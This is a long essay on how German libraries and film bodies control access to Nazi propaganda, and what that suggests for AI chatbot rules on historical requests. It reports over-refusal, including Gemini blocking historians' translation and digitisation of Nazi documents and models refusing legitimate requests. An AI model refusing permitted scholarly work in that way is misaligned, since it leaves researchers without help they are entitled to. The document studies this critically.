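# Access to harmful historical material in archives, museums and libraries as a model for AI content policy

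## The material, the three controls and the question for AI

Archives, museums and libraries keep a lot of propaganda and hate material because scholars, teachers and courts need it, and they have established ways to control who uses it and how. People now bring the same material to AI chatbots. For example, a historian might paste in the German text of *The Germ*, the leading article in Der Stürmer from September 1938, and ask for an English translation. Julius Streicher published this antisemitic newspaper in Germany from 1923 to 1945. The article's writer likens Jews to germs in a human body, and other peoples' hostility towards them to the body's defences.

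A library that holds that issue would first decide what to require of the reader. Some libraries require an identity document and a signed promise of scholarly or teaching use, as on Universitätsbibliothek Würzburg's *Erklärung zur Benutzung von Sonderbeständen*, a form for readers of Nazi propaganda. Others require nothing. Oorlogsbronnen's *The Striker, Number 32, August 1938*, a catalogue record on a Dutch portal for wartime sources, describes an issue from a few weeks earlier and carries the line "No restrictions on access". Either way, the library's part ends once the reader has the issue, and translating it is left to the historian.

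A chatbot starts with the text because it has almost nothing else to go on. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation, intent, downstream use" or the safeguards that exist outside the model. The model can translate the whole article, with or without a historical note, summarise it, ask what the translation is for, or decline. On its own it cannot check a passport or keep the English text inside a reading room. When it translates or summarises, it also writes new text, which a librarian does not do for a reader at the desk.

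### What the material is, and why anyone keeps it

Harmful historical material means surviving texts, films, images and objects that people made to spread hatred, propaganda or violence, and that institutions keep as evidence of the past. A survivor's account of a massacre falls outside this definition, however terrible it is to read, because the survivor did not write it for those purposes. A new imitation of a Nazi leaflet, which a model can produce in seconds, also falls outside it because it is not evidence of the past.

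The oldest reason for keeping harmful material is to preserve evidence. Alfred Wiener, a German Jew who campaigned against Nazism in the 1920s and 1930s, collected proof of antisemitism and persecution as they happened. After he fled to Amsterdam in 1933, his archive supplied the facts for campaigns against the regime, according to the Wiener Holocaust Library's *Our History*. The London library that grew out of the archive holds Nazi documents and some of the earliest accounts by survivors.

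The news agency JTA reports that information from Wiener and his associates formed part of the evidence at Nuremberg and at Adolf Eichmann's trial in Jerusalem in 1961. The case against Julius Streicher rested heavily on his newspaper, since a court trying someone for incitement needs the words themselves. Prosecutors at Nuremberg produced 23 *Stürmer* articles from 1938 to 1941. In the text reproduced in PHDN's *Crimes against Peace*, the judges described a leading article from September 1938 as typical of his teaching. Harvard's Nuremberg collection still holds an earlier article, *Leading Article by Julius Streicher from "Der Stuermer" of September 1936*, labelled as prosecution exhibit 170.

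Teachers need this material too, and many curators think it helps people recognise the same ideas when they return. In January 2025 the Wiener Holocaust Library put more than 150,000 documents and photographs online. Its director, Toby Simpson, told Who Do You Think You Are? Magazine, in *The need to defend the truth has been given new urgency* (2025), that the evidence should be open to all "regardless of their location, prior knowledge or means", and said resurgent antisemitism made this urgent. On this view, someone who has seen a 1938 newspaper compare people to germs will recognise the comparison when a politician applies it to another group. That is plausible, though Simpson presents it as a belief rather than a research finding.

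Some of these reasons require many more readers than others. A court needs the file to exist and a few dozen people to read it, but the public can learn to recognise propaganda only if a large number of people have seen it. An institution can therefore lock propaganda away with little loss if the material is mainly for prosecutors and specialists, but not if schoolchildren are meant to recognise it.

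### Three controls on one newspaper article

Institutions mostly rely on three controls, usually in combination. Each does something quite different to the 1938 article when it acts alone.

Tiered access means giving different readers different levels of access to the same holding, from open display through supervised reading to none. Used alone, it would put the newspaper in a closed stack. A doctoral student might read it at a desk under a librarian's supervision, a school class might see the front page in a display case, and a casual visitor might see nothing. The student would read the text without any explanation. The control also applies only inside the building. The US government printed the prosecutors' partial English translation of this article in 1946, and anyone can now read that translation on an open website.

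Contextualisation means attaching explanation to an item (notes, an introduction, a label, a discussion) so that people read it as evidence and not as a message. Used alone, it would leave the article open to everyone, and a reader who only wanted the slogans could skip the explanation or copy the text without it. Calvin University's online German Propaganda Archive adds a paragraph headed "Background" above a translated *Stürmer* editorial, Ernst Hiemer's *Our Faith* (1943). In it, the archive's editor dates the piece, summarises its claims and dismisses it as "confident boasting, without much fact to back it up". The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's record for *Der Stürmer, Nummer 10, September 1938* has a longer narrative, which runs from the paper's slogan to Streicher's conviction and execution. A content warning gives much less information, because it only notifies readers that something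 offensive or distressing follows, without explaining what it is or where it came from.

A researcher credential is proof of identity, affiliation or training that an institution requires before granting access. Institutions often also ask for a purpose declaration, a signed statement of how the reader will use the material. If a credential is the only control, a historian with a university card can take the article away and read it unsupervised, without explanatory notes, while a retired teacher with the same interest but no card is refused. The credential is still useful because it gives the institution a name to pursue if the material turns up where it should not, but it does not stop a reader who has a real university post and bad intentions.

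### Using words and mentioning them

Librarians can hand over a hateful newspaper without anyone supposing that they agree with it. Behind that lies an old distinction in the philosophy of language. To use words is to say something with them; to mention them is to talk about the words, or to report that someone else said them. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, a study of software that detects hate speech and misinformation, give this pair:

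- "Jews are born greedy"
- "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes"

A program that searches for offensive phrases will find the same four words in both sentences, but only the short one is used to assert the slander. Someone who writes the long one mentions the words in order to reject them.

Punctuation is of limited help in telling use from mention, because people writing online often leave out the quotation marks. Gligorić and colleagues also showed that confusing the two leads to further errors. When GPT-4 misjudged whether a statement used or mentioned its offending words, it went on to label 16% of the rebuttals in that group as hate speech or misinformation, compared with under 5% when it judged correctly. GPT-4 is several generations old and its error rates are out of date, but the way one mistake led to the other is still relevant.

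The Nuremberg judges relied on the same distinction when they convicted the publisher of Der Stürmer. Their judgment repeated the newspaper's phrase "a disseminator of diseases" as evidence of incitement.

In *LLMs for Translation* (2025), the Stanford historian Tekgürler, who tested Google's Gemini on an Ottoman memoir, calls it "debatable" whether translation is a case of mention. Tekgürler also notes that the two have much in common, since courts, teachers and journalists all depend on translation to report what somebody else said. The difficulty is that the framing is separate from the translated text. In the rebuttal above, the words "the charge that" are in the same sentence as the slander. When the historian asks for a translation, the framing is in the request, and the output is a complete hateful article in fluent English, without quotation marks, that anyone could copy and use as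 a leaflet.

Quotation has the same problem in a milder form. One quoted line inside a page of analysis is plainly a mention, but forty quoted lines under a one-line heading come close to reprinting. Translation also opens the material to readers who don't know German. This matters little for the 1938 leader, since the prosecutors put much the same words into English eighty years ago. It matters more for an obscure pamphlet that nobody has translated, because the model would be giving those readers access they didn't have.

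OpenAI's February 2025 rules allowed a model to transform text that a user supplied, even in some categories of content that the model was not supposed to produce freely, according to Mowshowitz's commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

### How a chatbot's behaviour is set

Four things decide what happens to the historian's request, and they do not always agree.

The deepest control is training. A company first trains a language model to predict text across a very large body of writing, then trains it further on example conversations and on judgements of good and bad answers, until it behaves like an assistant. A readiness to translate, or a tendency to balk at slurs, ends up spread through billions of numbers in the model, so no one can change it by editing a single line.

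Companies therefore set out their training goals in a separate document. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives every instruction one of five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. A higher level overrides a lower one. Nobody in a conversation can override a root rule. Guidelines can be overridden implicitly, so a user who asks for a realistic pirate has permitted swearing. The current version dates from 29 October 2026, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a reorganisation around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions line by line and found them similar in philosophy and in practice (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026).

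A model may not follow its written rules and could, for example, refuse to translate Nazi newspapers even if the rules permit it. OpenAI said in March 2026 that its models did not yet fully match the document, because training lags behind revisions, cannot cover every rare case and sometimes teaches models things nobody intended.

The instructions of the business that deploys the model come next. OpenAI calls this business a developer. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the room that remains. A museum could build a visitor guide on the model and instruct it to translate anything in the collection, always giving the date and the publisher. The maker of a homework app for ten-year-olds could instruct the same model not to provide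 such translations. Users usually cannot see a developer's instructions.

OpenAI's 2025 rules also give quoted text no authority by default. If the pasted Stürmer article exhorts its readers to act, the model should treat the exhortation as material to work on, not as a command. This extends the distinction between use and mention from insults to orders.

Last, many services run a safety filter, a separate classifier that scores a prompt or an answer for harm and can block it. Tekgürler describes the filter around Gemini 1.5, which covered hate speech, harassment, dangerous content and sexually explicit content. It gave each passage two scores per category, one for how severe the harm would be and one for the system's confidence. A single category could trigger a block, and the filter stopped some passages of the memoir that the model translated well once Tekgürler had turned the filter off.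 A block by the filter and a refusal by the model can look similar to the user, which makes it hard to know whose rule to complain about.

### Refusal, over-refusal and the question

Older models used stock wording when they refused to answer. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, collected 144 bare refusals from OpenAI's GPT-4o and found that 72% were identical. Newer models vary the wording and give reasons. Refusals have also differed between companies. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 refused sensitive requests outright far more often than other models did, while Anthropic's Claude models tended to include some explanation. An explanation, unlike a stock apology, can help a historian reword the request or supply the missing background.

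Over-refusal is declining a harmless or legitimate request. Researchers measure it by asking a model safe questions that sound alarming and counting how often it declines. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, used 962 prompts from one published test and 214 from another. It had a second model label each reply as an answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and counted both kinds of refusal.

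Tests like this fit the historian's case badly. Their prompts are innocent questions that contain frightening words, whereas the 1938 article is hateful and only the purpose makes the request legitimate. These tests may also leave out purpose by design. *SSP-Bench* (2026) told the model that wrote its harmless questions to avoid phrases such as "for my thesis", on the ground that real users are direct and assume good faith. This is only an assumption about users, but if it is right, most people with a good reason will not state it unless somebody asks, as libraries that use a purpose declaration do.

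AI blocks have already interrupted historians' work. In *The humanities must have a role in overseeing AI ‘censorship’*, Waddington and de Blacquiere-Clarkson report that Gemini stopped partway through digitising a Nazi document. They want AI companies to let verified researchers override such blocks, much as a reader's card lets researchers use an archive.

Can AI companies base a model's rules for historical and educational requests on the practices of archives, museums and libraries? They would need a working equivalent for each control: different answers for different users or products instead of a locked stack, an explanation that stays attached to the translation, and some check on who is asking. People who favour restriction think the locked stack matters most, since a model can give the same article to millions of people. Those who favour open access with context would focus on the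 explanation. Others doubt that either helps much when people can find the text through a web search or a model can write a new one.

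## Locked collections in German research libraries

Many German research libraries let people read Nazi propaganda only in the reading room, and only if they sign a statement of why they want it. Librarians call the place where they keep such books the *Giftschrank*, or poison cabinet. At Münster's university library, it was three locked beechwood cupboards in the reading room, as Fülberth reports in *Indizierung in Bibliotheken heute* (2017), an overview of how German libraries restrict books. Elsewhere it is a separate closed stack, or just a code in the catalogue record.

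### Who has used the locked stack

Libraries locked books away for censors long before they did so with Nazi literature. In the sixteenth century the pope allowed Duke Albrecht V of Bavaria to collect Reformation writings for his court library in Munich, but borrowing them also required papal permission. Verch describes this case in *Giftschränke in Bibliotheken* (2021), a legal and historical study of the practice.

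The Nazi state also kept banned books in locked research collections. The students who burned books in May 1933 generally left academic libraries alone, and in September 1934 the education ministry told those libraries to go on collecting banned works for later research and for officials. Public libraries had to remove banned books, and some lost between half and four fifths of their holdings. State libraries took in the removed books, apart from duplicates, and had to keep them under lock and guard. University teachers, people from the Nazi party and anyone else with a sufficient scholarly reason could read them. Readers of Goebbels often need much the same justification today.

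The Bavarian State Library has six groups of locked books called Remota, Latin for "things removed", which librarians set up at different times and for different reasons. Remota III holds about 660 anti-Nazi writings, mostly from foreign publishers. The library bought them during the Nazi years and showed them only to people with special permission. According to Kellner (2017), in *Nationalsozialistisches Schrifttum in der Bayerischen Staatsbibliothek nach 1945 und heute*, these purchases had the support of Rudolf Buttmann, who became director in 1935 and had been the fourth person to join the re-founded Nazi party.

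In July 1945 the Bavarian culture ministry ordered academic libraries to exclude Nazi and antisemitic works from lending, just as they had previously excluded anti-Nazi ones. Libraries had to lock up the newly excluded works separately, and the head of the library could lend them to serious researchers on his or her own responsibility.

Allied Order No. 4 of 13 May 1946 at first required bookshops, publishers, schools and libraries to surrender Nazi and militarist works for destruction. The Bavarian State Library objected that courts, ministries and the military government would keep needing the works, and other academic libraries made similar arguments. On 10 August the Allies added an exception that let their commanders spare a limited number of copies for research. Germans with Allied permission could read these copies in special rooms under strict supervision.

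This was slow work in a bombed building. By September 1946 the Munich staff had removed 600 Nazi books from the reading room's reference shelves. But damp had disabled some of the lights, so they could not inspect the darker parts of the stacks, and the lockable doors they had ordered months earlier had not arrived. Kellner found "Sekr.", short for *sekretiert* ("locked away"), pencilled in some of the books.

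After Order No. 4 lapsed in West Germany in 1949, the occupation rules no longer required western libraries to keep their Nazi books apart, but many still did. The city library in Bielefeld, one of 18 libraries that the British had chosen as collection points, still has about 6,000 volumes in a locked stack. Readers there need a note from a university or a teacher and may not make copies. East Germany kept the order until 1955 and extended the system to writing that criticised socialism or the Soviet Union. Students needed a slip, known as a *Giftschein* or poison certificate, signed by a member of the teaching staff. Shortly before East Germany collapsed, the locked stack of the Deutsche Bücherei in Leipzig held around 100,000 volumes of erotica, Nazi and militarist works, and political literature.

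The history of locked collections makes them an awkward model to copy. The Nazi state, the Allies and the East German state all locked books away with an exception for scholars, and the system worked equally well for all of them. Whether a locked collection is defensible depends on who decides which books go into it and whether anyone can challenge those decisions.

### What Munich restricts today

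The Nazi-era books in Munich went back to their ordinary places in the closed stacks, probably in the later 1950s, but the conditions on reading them stayed. There are many of these books because Bavarian publishers must give the library copies of what they publish, and the Nazi party's publishing house, Eher, was in Munich. A catalogue search for Eher brings up more than 2,600 results.

Newer books cause more work, because the same deposit rule brings in the output of today's far-right publishers. Moravetz-Kuhlmann (2017), in *Porn, Bombs and Revisionism*, describes the procedure the library has used since 2005:

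| Status of the book | Where it stands | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| A court has banned it, or prosecutors have seized it | Remota V | Nobody, at least while the ban or seizure lasts |
| The federal youth-protection office has listed it for criminal content | Remota V | Adults, in the reading room, for a purpose the law recognises |
| Neither, but library staff judge that its content breaks the criminal law | Ordinary closed stacks, with a code in the record | The same |

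The last row is the difficult one, because librarians have to make a judgment that no court has made. Staff look for books that deny or play down the Holocaust or German massacres, deny Germany's responsibility for the war, glorify Nazism, incite hatred of Jews, spread Islamist hatred or teach people how to kill. They have an internal list of 112 publishers to watch, but they don't restrict a book just because its publisher is on the list. Of 1,004 titles on the history specialists' checklist, 357 are restricted. Moravetz-Kuhlmann takes this as a sign of restraint. The figure suggests that reviewers often decide against restricting a book, but it doesn't show whether they restricted the right ones. Across the whole library, 2,256 book records had the restricted code in May 2017.

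The library also leaves politically extreme titles out of its new-acquisitions service for historians, because it does not want to advertise them.

### One request, step by step

Suppose the historian with the 1938 issue of *Der Stürmer* had to request it at a library that uses the form from Universitätsbibliothek Würzburg, or the almost identical one from Universitätsbibliothek Eichstätt-Ingolstadt. The request would go like this:

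1. The historian fills in a name, library number, nationality, date of birth, address and occupation, and then the type and number of an identity document, with the place and date of issue.
2. Next comes the item, by shelf mark and short title.
3. The conditions follow. The historian may not borrow the item, and may use it only for scholarly or teaching purposes. Eichstätt's version adds that these must be the reader's own purposes, which rules out collecting material for a friend.
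4. The historian may have copies of an excerpt, up to 20 pages, but may not pass them on beyond the immediate purpose or distribute them in any other way.
5. The form gives the reason for the restriction: the item is "tendentious literature", in this case Nazi propaganda, with racist and antisemitic content. Four sections of the criminal code follow.
6. The historian signs a statement of knowing these provisions, of being liable to prosecution for breaking them, and of using the item only for scholarship or teaching.

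The 20-page limit would stop someone from copying a whole book, but a newspaper's leading article fits well within it.

The historian has to say very little about the research. The form has no line for a project, university or supervisor, and every reader signs the same preprinted statement of purpose, whether or not it is true. The signature carries some weight because the reader also provides an identity document, so the library can trace a leaked copy to a name. The library also ends up with a record of who read what, which reduces readers' privacy. Readers get no help with understanding the text, whereas German cinemas show certain Nazi films only with an introduction and a discussion.

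The Jewish Museum Berlin is stricter about purpose. Its permission covers only the project the applicant has named, so a researcher who obtained material for a thesis could not automatically use it in a later exhibition. Würzburg's general wording would cover both uses if the exhibition counted as scholarship or teaching.

In Munich, readers go to a special counter and state their purpose in writing. Staff check the statement, hand over the book for a limited time and, where there is room, assign a particular seat. Readers promise not to photograph or scan anything, and they return the book to the counter afterwards. It is unclear how thorough the check is. Kellner writes that readers must prove their purpose, while Moravetz-Kuhlmann, in the same journal issue, explains that a signature on the form is the proof. The two accounts are consistent only if the check is light. A light check would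 be normal, since Fülberth found that most German libraries accept a simple written declaration, though some still require a university supervisor's signature.

### The law behind the forms

Three sections of the German criminal code matter most here. Section 86 prohibits spreading the propaganda of unconstitutional organisations, including material meant to continue the aims of a former Nazi organisation. Section 86a prohibits spreading their symbols, such as the swastika. Section 130 covers incitement to hatred against parts of the population, including Holocaust denial. A library can legally keep such material on its shelves, but it risks committing an offence if it spreads it.

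In 1979 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that section 86 does not cover unaltered copies of *Mein Kampf*. It reasoned that the book could not be directed against the democratic order of the Federal Republic, because that order did not exist when Hitler wrote it. Upmeier quotes the ruling in *NS-Schrifttum in Bibliotheken aus rechtlicher Sicht*, a set of slides for librarians. The same reasoning excludes other unchanged Nazi originals from section 86, although an editor can bring one back under it by adding a preface with a message for the present. Section 130 can apply to a text of any age, because it protects people and public peace.

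Section 130 is therefore the one that matters for the 1938 newspaper, although both forms cite section 86 first. Both also cite section 131 for incitement to racial hatred, but legislators had already moved that offence to section 130 when Häse wrote the thesis *Nationalsozialistische Literatur in Bibliotheken* (2010). Specialists disagree about swastikas in old books. Kellner reads section 86a as making no exception for works from before 1949, whereas *Extremistische Werke in Bibliotheken mit Pflichtexemplarrecht*, a thesis by Köcher (2023), concludes that librarians cannot be liable for swastikas in old books.

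All three sections are subject to the social adequacy clause, which is the reason libraries can show this material to anyone. It exempts an act that serves:

- civic education
- defence against unconstitutional aims
- art or scholarship
- research or teaching
- reporting on current events or history
- similar purposes, such as defending someone in a criminal trial

Older guides cite the clause as paragraph 3 of section 86. Parliament moved it to paragraph 4 in 2021 and left the list of purposes as it was.

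The clause concerns the purpose of the act, not the person's status, so a retired teacher with no university card can qualify by doing research, while a professor who wants leaflets for a rally cannot. A library that requires a supervisor's signature is adding its own condition, presumably because a signature is easier to check than an intention. The forms are also narrower than the law, because they allow only scholarly and teaching use. A journalist or a novelist has a legal ground for reading the newspaper, but the forms don't include it. A company that modelled a chatbot's rules on the clause would ask users what the text is for, which they can answer in a message. If it modelled them on the supervisor's signature, it would have to verify who the users are.

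Lawyers also disagree about what counts as spreading, and Fülberth sets out two positions. Gabriele Beger argued in 2001 that handing a book to an adult in the library is not spreading, and that even a home loan is acceptable if the reader has shown a scholarly purpose. Arne Upmeier wrote in 2015 that a library cannot control what happens to a book once it leaves the building, while strict reading-room use gives only one person access and so is not spreading. Verch adds that, under settled case law, giving a banned text to a single person can be an offence if there is no reason to expect that person to keep it confidential. This explains why libraries ban loans and passing copies to others, since both could let the text reach people beyond the approved reader.

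Librarians seem to face little legal risk in practice. By 2023, Köcher had found no judgment against a library employee for any of these offences, and notes that even helping to spread a text is an offence only if done intentionally.

Under separate youth protection rules, a federal office keeps a list of media that are harmful to minors, and libraries may give listed items only to adults. The office does not list works from before 1954 unless someone reissues them, so Nazi originals are generally missing from the list, however harmful they are. But the law also restricts unlisted works that are obviously and seriously harmful, so libraries still have to consider readers' ages. Upmeier advises them to get parents' consent and perhaps a teacher's confirmation that a pupil needs the book for a school project, and to refuse if there are concrete signs of another purpose. The German National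 Library avoids the problem by admitting only adults. The Bavarian State Library has admitted pupils aged 16 and over since 2008, and found its system of codes useful for keeping restricted books away from them.

### The same book in different libraries

Nobody collects national figures on restricted books. Verch's figures for individual university libraries range from fewer than 30 volumes in Aachen and Wuppertal to several hundred in Dortmund and Hamburg and more than 5,000 in Bielefeld. These differences could simply reflect what each library owns, so it is more useful to compare one title across several catalogues.

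In 2010, Häse compared how five libraries in Berlin, Bielefeld, Bremen, Hamburg and Hanover handled loans of four Nazi-era books. One library lent out a 1934 work by Joseph Goebbels on the nature of National Socialism without conditions, and the other four did not lend it. Most also refused to lend *Rassenpolitische Erziehung* ("Education in Racial Policy") by Walter Groß, who ran the party's office for racial policy, but only two of the five required proof of a scholarly purpose.

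The other two books had less obvious authors and titles, and two of the five libraries lent them. One was Hans Steen's *Die Rothschilds in Paris* (1943), which sounds like a family history. Häse read it and found an attack on Jews throughout, with comparisons to spiders and octopuses, and thought that section 130 might well apply. With only four books and five catalogues, the difference between one library lending a book and two lending it proves little, but the results show that access to the same text depended on the city.

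This is partly because no binding rule has existed since the occupation, and partly because of how staff find such books. Christine Brandenburger, who runs the law branch of Leipzig's university library, told Köcher that a librarian can recognise extremist content only with the book in hand. But libraries share catalogue records, so many books reach the shelf without anyone there examining them, and the shared catalogue Köcher asked about had no dedicated field for a warning that a text may be criminal. When Brandenburger is unsure, she relies on her gut feeling or asks colleagues. In one case in Dresden, a reader noticed the problem and told her.

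Libraries also differ in how much they tell readers. Fülberth reports that the catalogues in Hamburg and Hanover display the full reason for a restriction, while the Munich catalogue notes only that readers must prove a scholarly purpose. Some libraries mark the books themselves. Munich stopped doing so, and its restricted books now look like any others in the stacks. In 2011, Hamburg reviewed its whole locked room and returned the volumes that no longer met its criteria to the ordinary stacks. Without such reviews, a book can stay locked up long after the reason for restricting it has gone.

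When Häse visited the Berlin State Library, readers had to use works by leading Nazis at one of 16 seats near a staffed desk and could not photocopy them. They could still order digital scans, a loophole the library knew about and was trying to close.

### Restriction, neutrality and censorship

Librarians disagree on whether any of this is censorship. Fülberth thinks it is not, because readers with a scholarly purpose can still see the books and can buy most of them in shops. Verch points out that the German constitution forbids censorship before publication but allows proportionate restrictions afterwards. Hermann Leskien, a former director of the Bavarian State Library, was more willing to use the word. In 2002 he wrote that censorship in libraries always comes after publication, that no society manages without some protection of this kind, and that each period has to decide again how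 much is right.

In 2006 the right-wing newspaper *Junge Freiheit* compared the Munich library's new procedure to conditions in East Germany. A reader accused the library of censorship for holding only a small part of the output of Kopp, a publisher of conspiracy theories and wellness books. The library could reply that it had bought 86 Kopp titles on contemporary history and restricted six of them, and that collecting everything Kopp published was another library's job because Kopp is not a Bavarian publisher.

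Other people ask why the library has far-right books at all. In 2004 the memorial centre at Oradour, the French village whose inhabitants the SS murdered in 1944, asked the library to stop the uncontrolled circulation of a French revisionist's works that French courts had banned. The library could not easily establish whether the French ruling applied in Germany, so it restricted every edition it had to adults with a lawful purpose. Moravetz-Kuhlmann wonders whether the library may have found the right balance. Criticism from both sides is weak evidence of this. A better argument is that restriction can bring in material that would otherwise stay in private homes, as when a well-known historian gave the library books from a private collection on Nazism, confident that they would not fall into the wrong hands.

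A sharper dispute began in 2015, when the city library in Duisburg removed every book by Akif Pirinçci, a novelist who had spoken at rallies of the anti-Islam movement Pegida. None of the books was illegal to distribute. The library's director, Jan-Pieter Barbian, argued that authors who despise other people and democracy have no place in a public library. Other librarians replied that a library might exclude particular books that attack the constitution, but should not ban an author's entire work.

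The underlying question is whether a library can or should be neutral. The American library scholar R. David Lankes says it cannot, because librarians believe in privacy, democracy and hearing many views, and he counts each of these beliefs as a bias. Karsten Schuldt has similarly argued that all library work rests on some view of the world, and that claims to stand outside such views deserve suspicion. Katharina Leyrer also considers a neutral collection impossible, but wants librarians to keep neutrality as a working rule and to tell readers about likely distortions.

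In *Neutralität*, Rösch (2026), a former member of the German library associations' ethics commission, defends the ideal of neutrality against these critics. Rösch concedes that nobody achieves perfect neutrality, but sees arbitrary choice as the alternative to trying. Judges are not free of bias either, and no one concludes that they should stop trying to be impartial. Rösch also separates two things that the critics tend to merge, arguing that a library should be neutral between political parties but need not be neutral about constitutional values such as human dignity.

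Rösch also responds to far-right groups that appeal to neutrality to get their own books into libraries and books on racism or gender out. Using the same distinction, Rösch argues that a sufficiently large library should stock books on gender and racism because they belong to current debate, and should stock some right-wing populist books for the same reason, provided they do not break the criminal law. The library has no duty to buy every such book or accept every donation.

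Rösch rejects the charge that choosing books is itself censorship, arguing that librarians select books to give access while censors act to prevent it. The distinction is reasonable, but it depends on a motive that readers cannot see when they notice a book is missing. Rösch's practical advice that libraries publish their criteria for buying books is more useful here, because it lets people compare a decision with the rule.

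Rösch also wants libraries to put right-wing populist books in context, mainly by offering other views on the same subject and holding critical events. The city library in Münster was more direct and placed notes in certain books stating that the content was disputed and that the library provided them for the sake of free expression and information. Rösch reports that a court prohibited the notes. They were content warnings rather than contextualisation, because they did not explain what was wrong with the books.

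## Nazi films shown only with an introduction and discussion

A German cinema can screen *Jud Süß*, the most notorious antisemitic feature film of the Nazi period, without asking viewers to sign anything or show identification. However, it must have an expert introduce the film and must offer a discussion afterwards. The same condition applies to another 43 films. Such a film is called a *Vorbehaltsfilm* in German, roughly "film with reservations", and a restricted film in English. Unlike the rules for the locked library collections, this one relies almost entirely on explaining the material to viewers.

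### From 1,200 films to 44

The German film industry made about 1,200 feature films under the Nazi regime. After the war the Allies confiscated them and released only some. The number banned is usually given as 300, as in The Berliner's *EXBlicks* (2016), but it varied by place and year. In *Von Kanonen und Spatzen*, a history of the banned films, Hoppe found lists of up to 385 titles, and 540 different titles across all the lists. The occupying powers drew up separate lists, rarely had every film available to check, and cleared titles one at a time, so hardly any two lists match.

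Much of the later fall in the number of banned films had commercial causes. From 1949 the film industry's own ratings body, the FSK, cleared banned films for release, often on condition that the distributor cut them. The critic Behn (2016), in *Vorbehaltsfilme*, attributes the re-cut versions mainly to economic interests and the nostalgia of the war generation. Video cassettes brought a new wave of applications from 1979, a public argument followed, and in 1996 the FSK withdrew some of its decisions. The early cuts targeted swastikas and party emblems, but film scholar Lea Wohl von Haselberg, who wrote the preface to Rother's *Muster der Propaganda* (2025), objects that they left the films' deeper values in place, including the fantasy of a society without Jews.

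There are now 44 restricted films. *How Germany deals with Nazi propaganda films today* (Kürten, 2017) gives this figure in an interview with Anne Siegmayer, who was responsible for restricted films at the Friedrich Wilhelm Murnau Foundation in Wiesbaden. She knew of no film that the foundation had added since the Allied lists. A research project that began in 2025 works with the same 44 films.

### The owner's rule

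The foundation decides because it owns the rights to most of these films. The Allies had ruled that no German government could control the old film stock again, and it ended up with the media company Bertelsmann. When plans to sell it abroad became known, a private non-profit foundation was set up instead, and it began work in 1966. Ernst Szebedits, the foundation's chairman in 2016, gives this account in Goethe-Institut's *50th anniversary of the Murnau Foundation* (2016). The foundation now looks after about 3,000 films, including *Metropolis*.

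The foundation's board reviews the restricted films individually, and Siegmayer names incitement, racism, antisemitism and the glorification of war as general criteria. The foundation has no rights to a few of the restricted films, such as *The Eternal Jew* (1940), a propaganda film in the form of a documentary that sets pictures of Jews alongside swarming rats. The Federal Archives also hold some of the restricted films.

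This makes the rule a condition that a copyright owner sets without a court's backing. Hoppe points out that limits on access conflict with the constitutional freedoms of expression and information, so they need a special justification. The Friedrich-Wilhelm-Murnau-Stiftung, in its constitution (2025), asks companies that exploit its films to respect the public interest where possible. But the foundation, which decides which Nazi-era films need a speaker, gets most of its income from film rights and earns money when cinemas and broadcasters show the others without one. That is a good reason for it to publish its criteria, as Rösch wanted libraries to do, though it doesn't mean the foundation has chosen badly.

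### A class goes to see "Jud Süß"

Veit Harlan directed *Jud Süß* in 1940 on a commission from Joseph Goebbels. The film is loosely based on the life of Joseph Süß Oppenheimer, financial adviser to an eighteenth-century duke of Württemberg, but turns him into a schemer and a rapist. It ends with his execution and a plea to keep the country free of Jews. About 22 million people saw it in cinemas in the early 1940s.

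*Zur Gegenwartsbedeutung der Vergangenheit*, a 2018 brochure from North Rhine-Westphalia's civic education agency (Landeszentrale für politische Bildung NRW), explains how a school could book the film. The teacher contacted the Institut für Kino und Filmkultur, a film education body with the same street address as the foundation. There was no set form. The institute arranged the details with the school and the cinema, and sent a speaker. The brochure recommended the film for years 10 and 11, when pupils are about 15 to 17. Pupils paid €3 each, and teachers got in free.

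The event took about three hours. The film runs for a little over an hour and a half, which left more than an hour for talking. Before the film, the speaker explained who had made it and what was happening in Germany at the time. Afterwards the speaker analysed it with the class, identified the propaganda techniques and related them to the present, including the open and hidden Nazi propaganda that young people come across online.

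The brochure describes these screenings as closed events only, but in practice the rule also allows public ones. *Zum Umgang mit NS-Filmen*, a policy note from the German Federal Film Board (FFA), requires both kinds of screening to have an expert introduction before the film and to offer a guided discussion after it. The host only has to offer the discussion, so people can leave when the film ends. Siegmayer remembers an older man in the foundation's own cinema who said that the Nazis had made no propaganda war films and asked to see more of the films. A woman jumped up, loudly disagreed and walked out.

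Viewers don't get a copy to take home. The trustees decided many years ago to keep the restricted films off television because people could have taped them and passed them on. The restriction affects teaching websites too. *The “Sacrificial Spirit” of the Youth on Film*, a page on the teaching site German History in Documents and Images, offers only a still from *Hitlerjunge Quex* (1933), about a boy who joins the Hitler Youth and is killed by communists. It explains that it cannot include a clip because the film is restricted. Yet a German film portal shows the first five minutes, with a note on the period, on its page *Hitlerjunge Quex. Ein Film vom Opfergeist der deutschen Jugend*. Perhaps the portal had permission that the teaching site lacked.

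### Why keep the speaker?

Siegmayer supports the rule out of concern that the films would encourage people who already lean towards Nazism. Siegmayer doubts that they could turn anyone into a Nazi today, since most of them now seem dull or unintentionally funny, although *Jud Süß* is still frightening. The foundation also wants to keep what Siegmayer calls "our authority over the interpretation", and does not want to put such material on the market without commentary.

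The rule can do little about people who already sympathise with the film, because they are unlikely to book a three-hour seminar when they can easily find a pirated copy online. It is more useful for everyone else. A pupil seeing *Jud Süß* for the first time, for example, can ask someone in the room questions about it.

Felix Moeller, who made the documentary *Verbotene Filme* (2014) about this argument, told The Berliner that releasing *Heimkehr* (1941) carried a diplomatic risk. The film shows Poles beating and killing members of Poland's German minority, and Moeller expected the foreign press to report its release as official approval. His documentary shows people leaving a screening of *Jud Süß* in Munich, ashamed and even nauseated at how far the film had drawn them in. Most of those interviewed thought the restrictions should stay for that reason.

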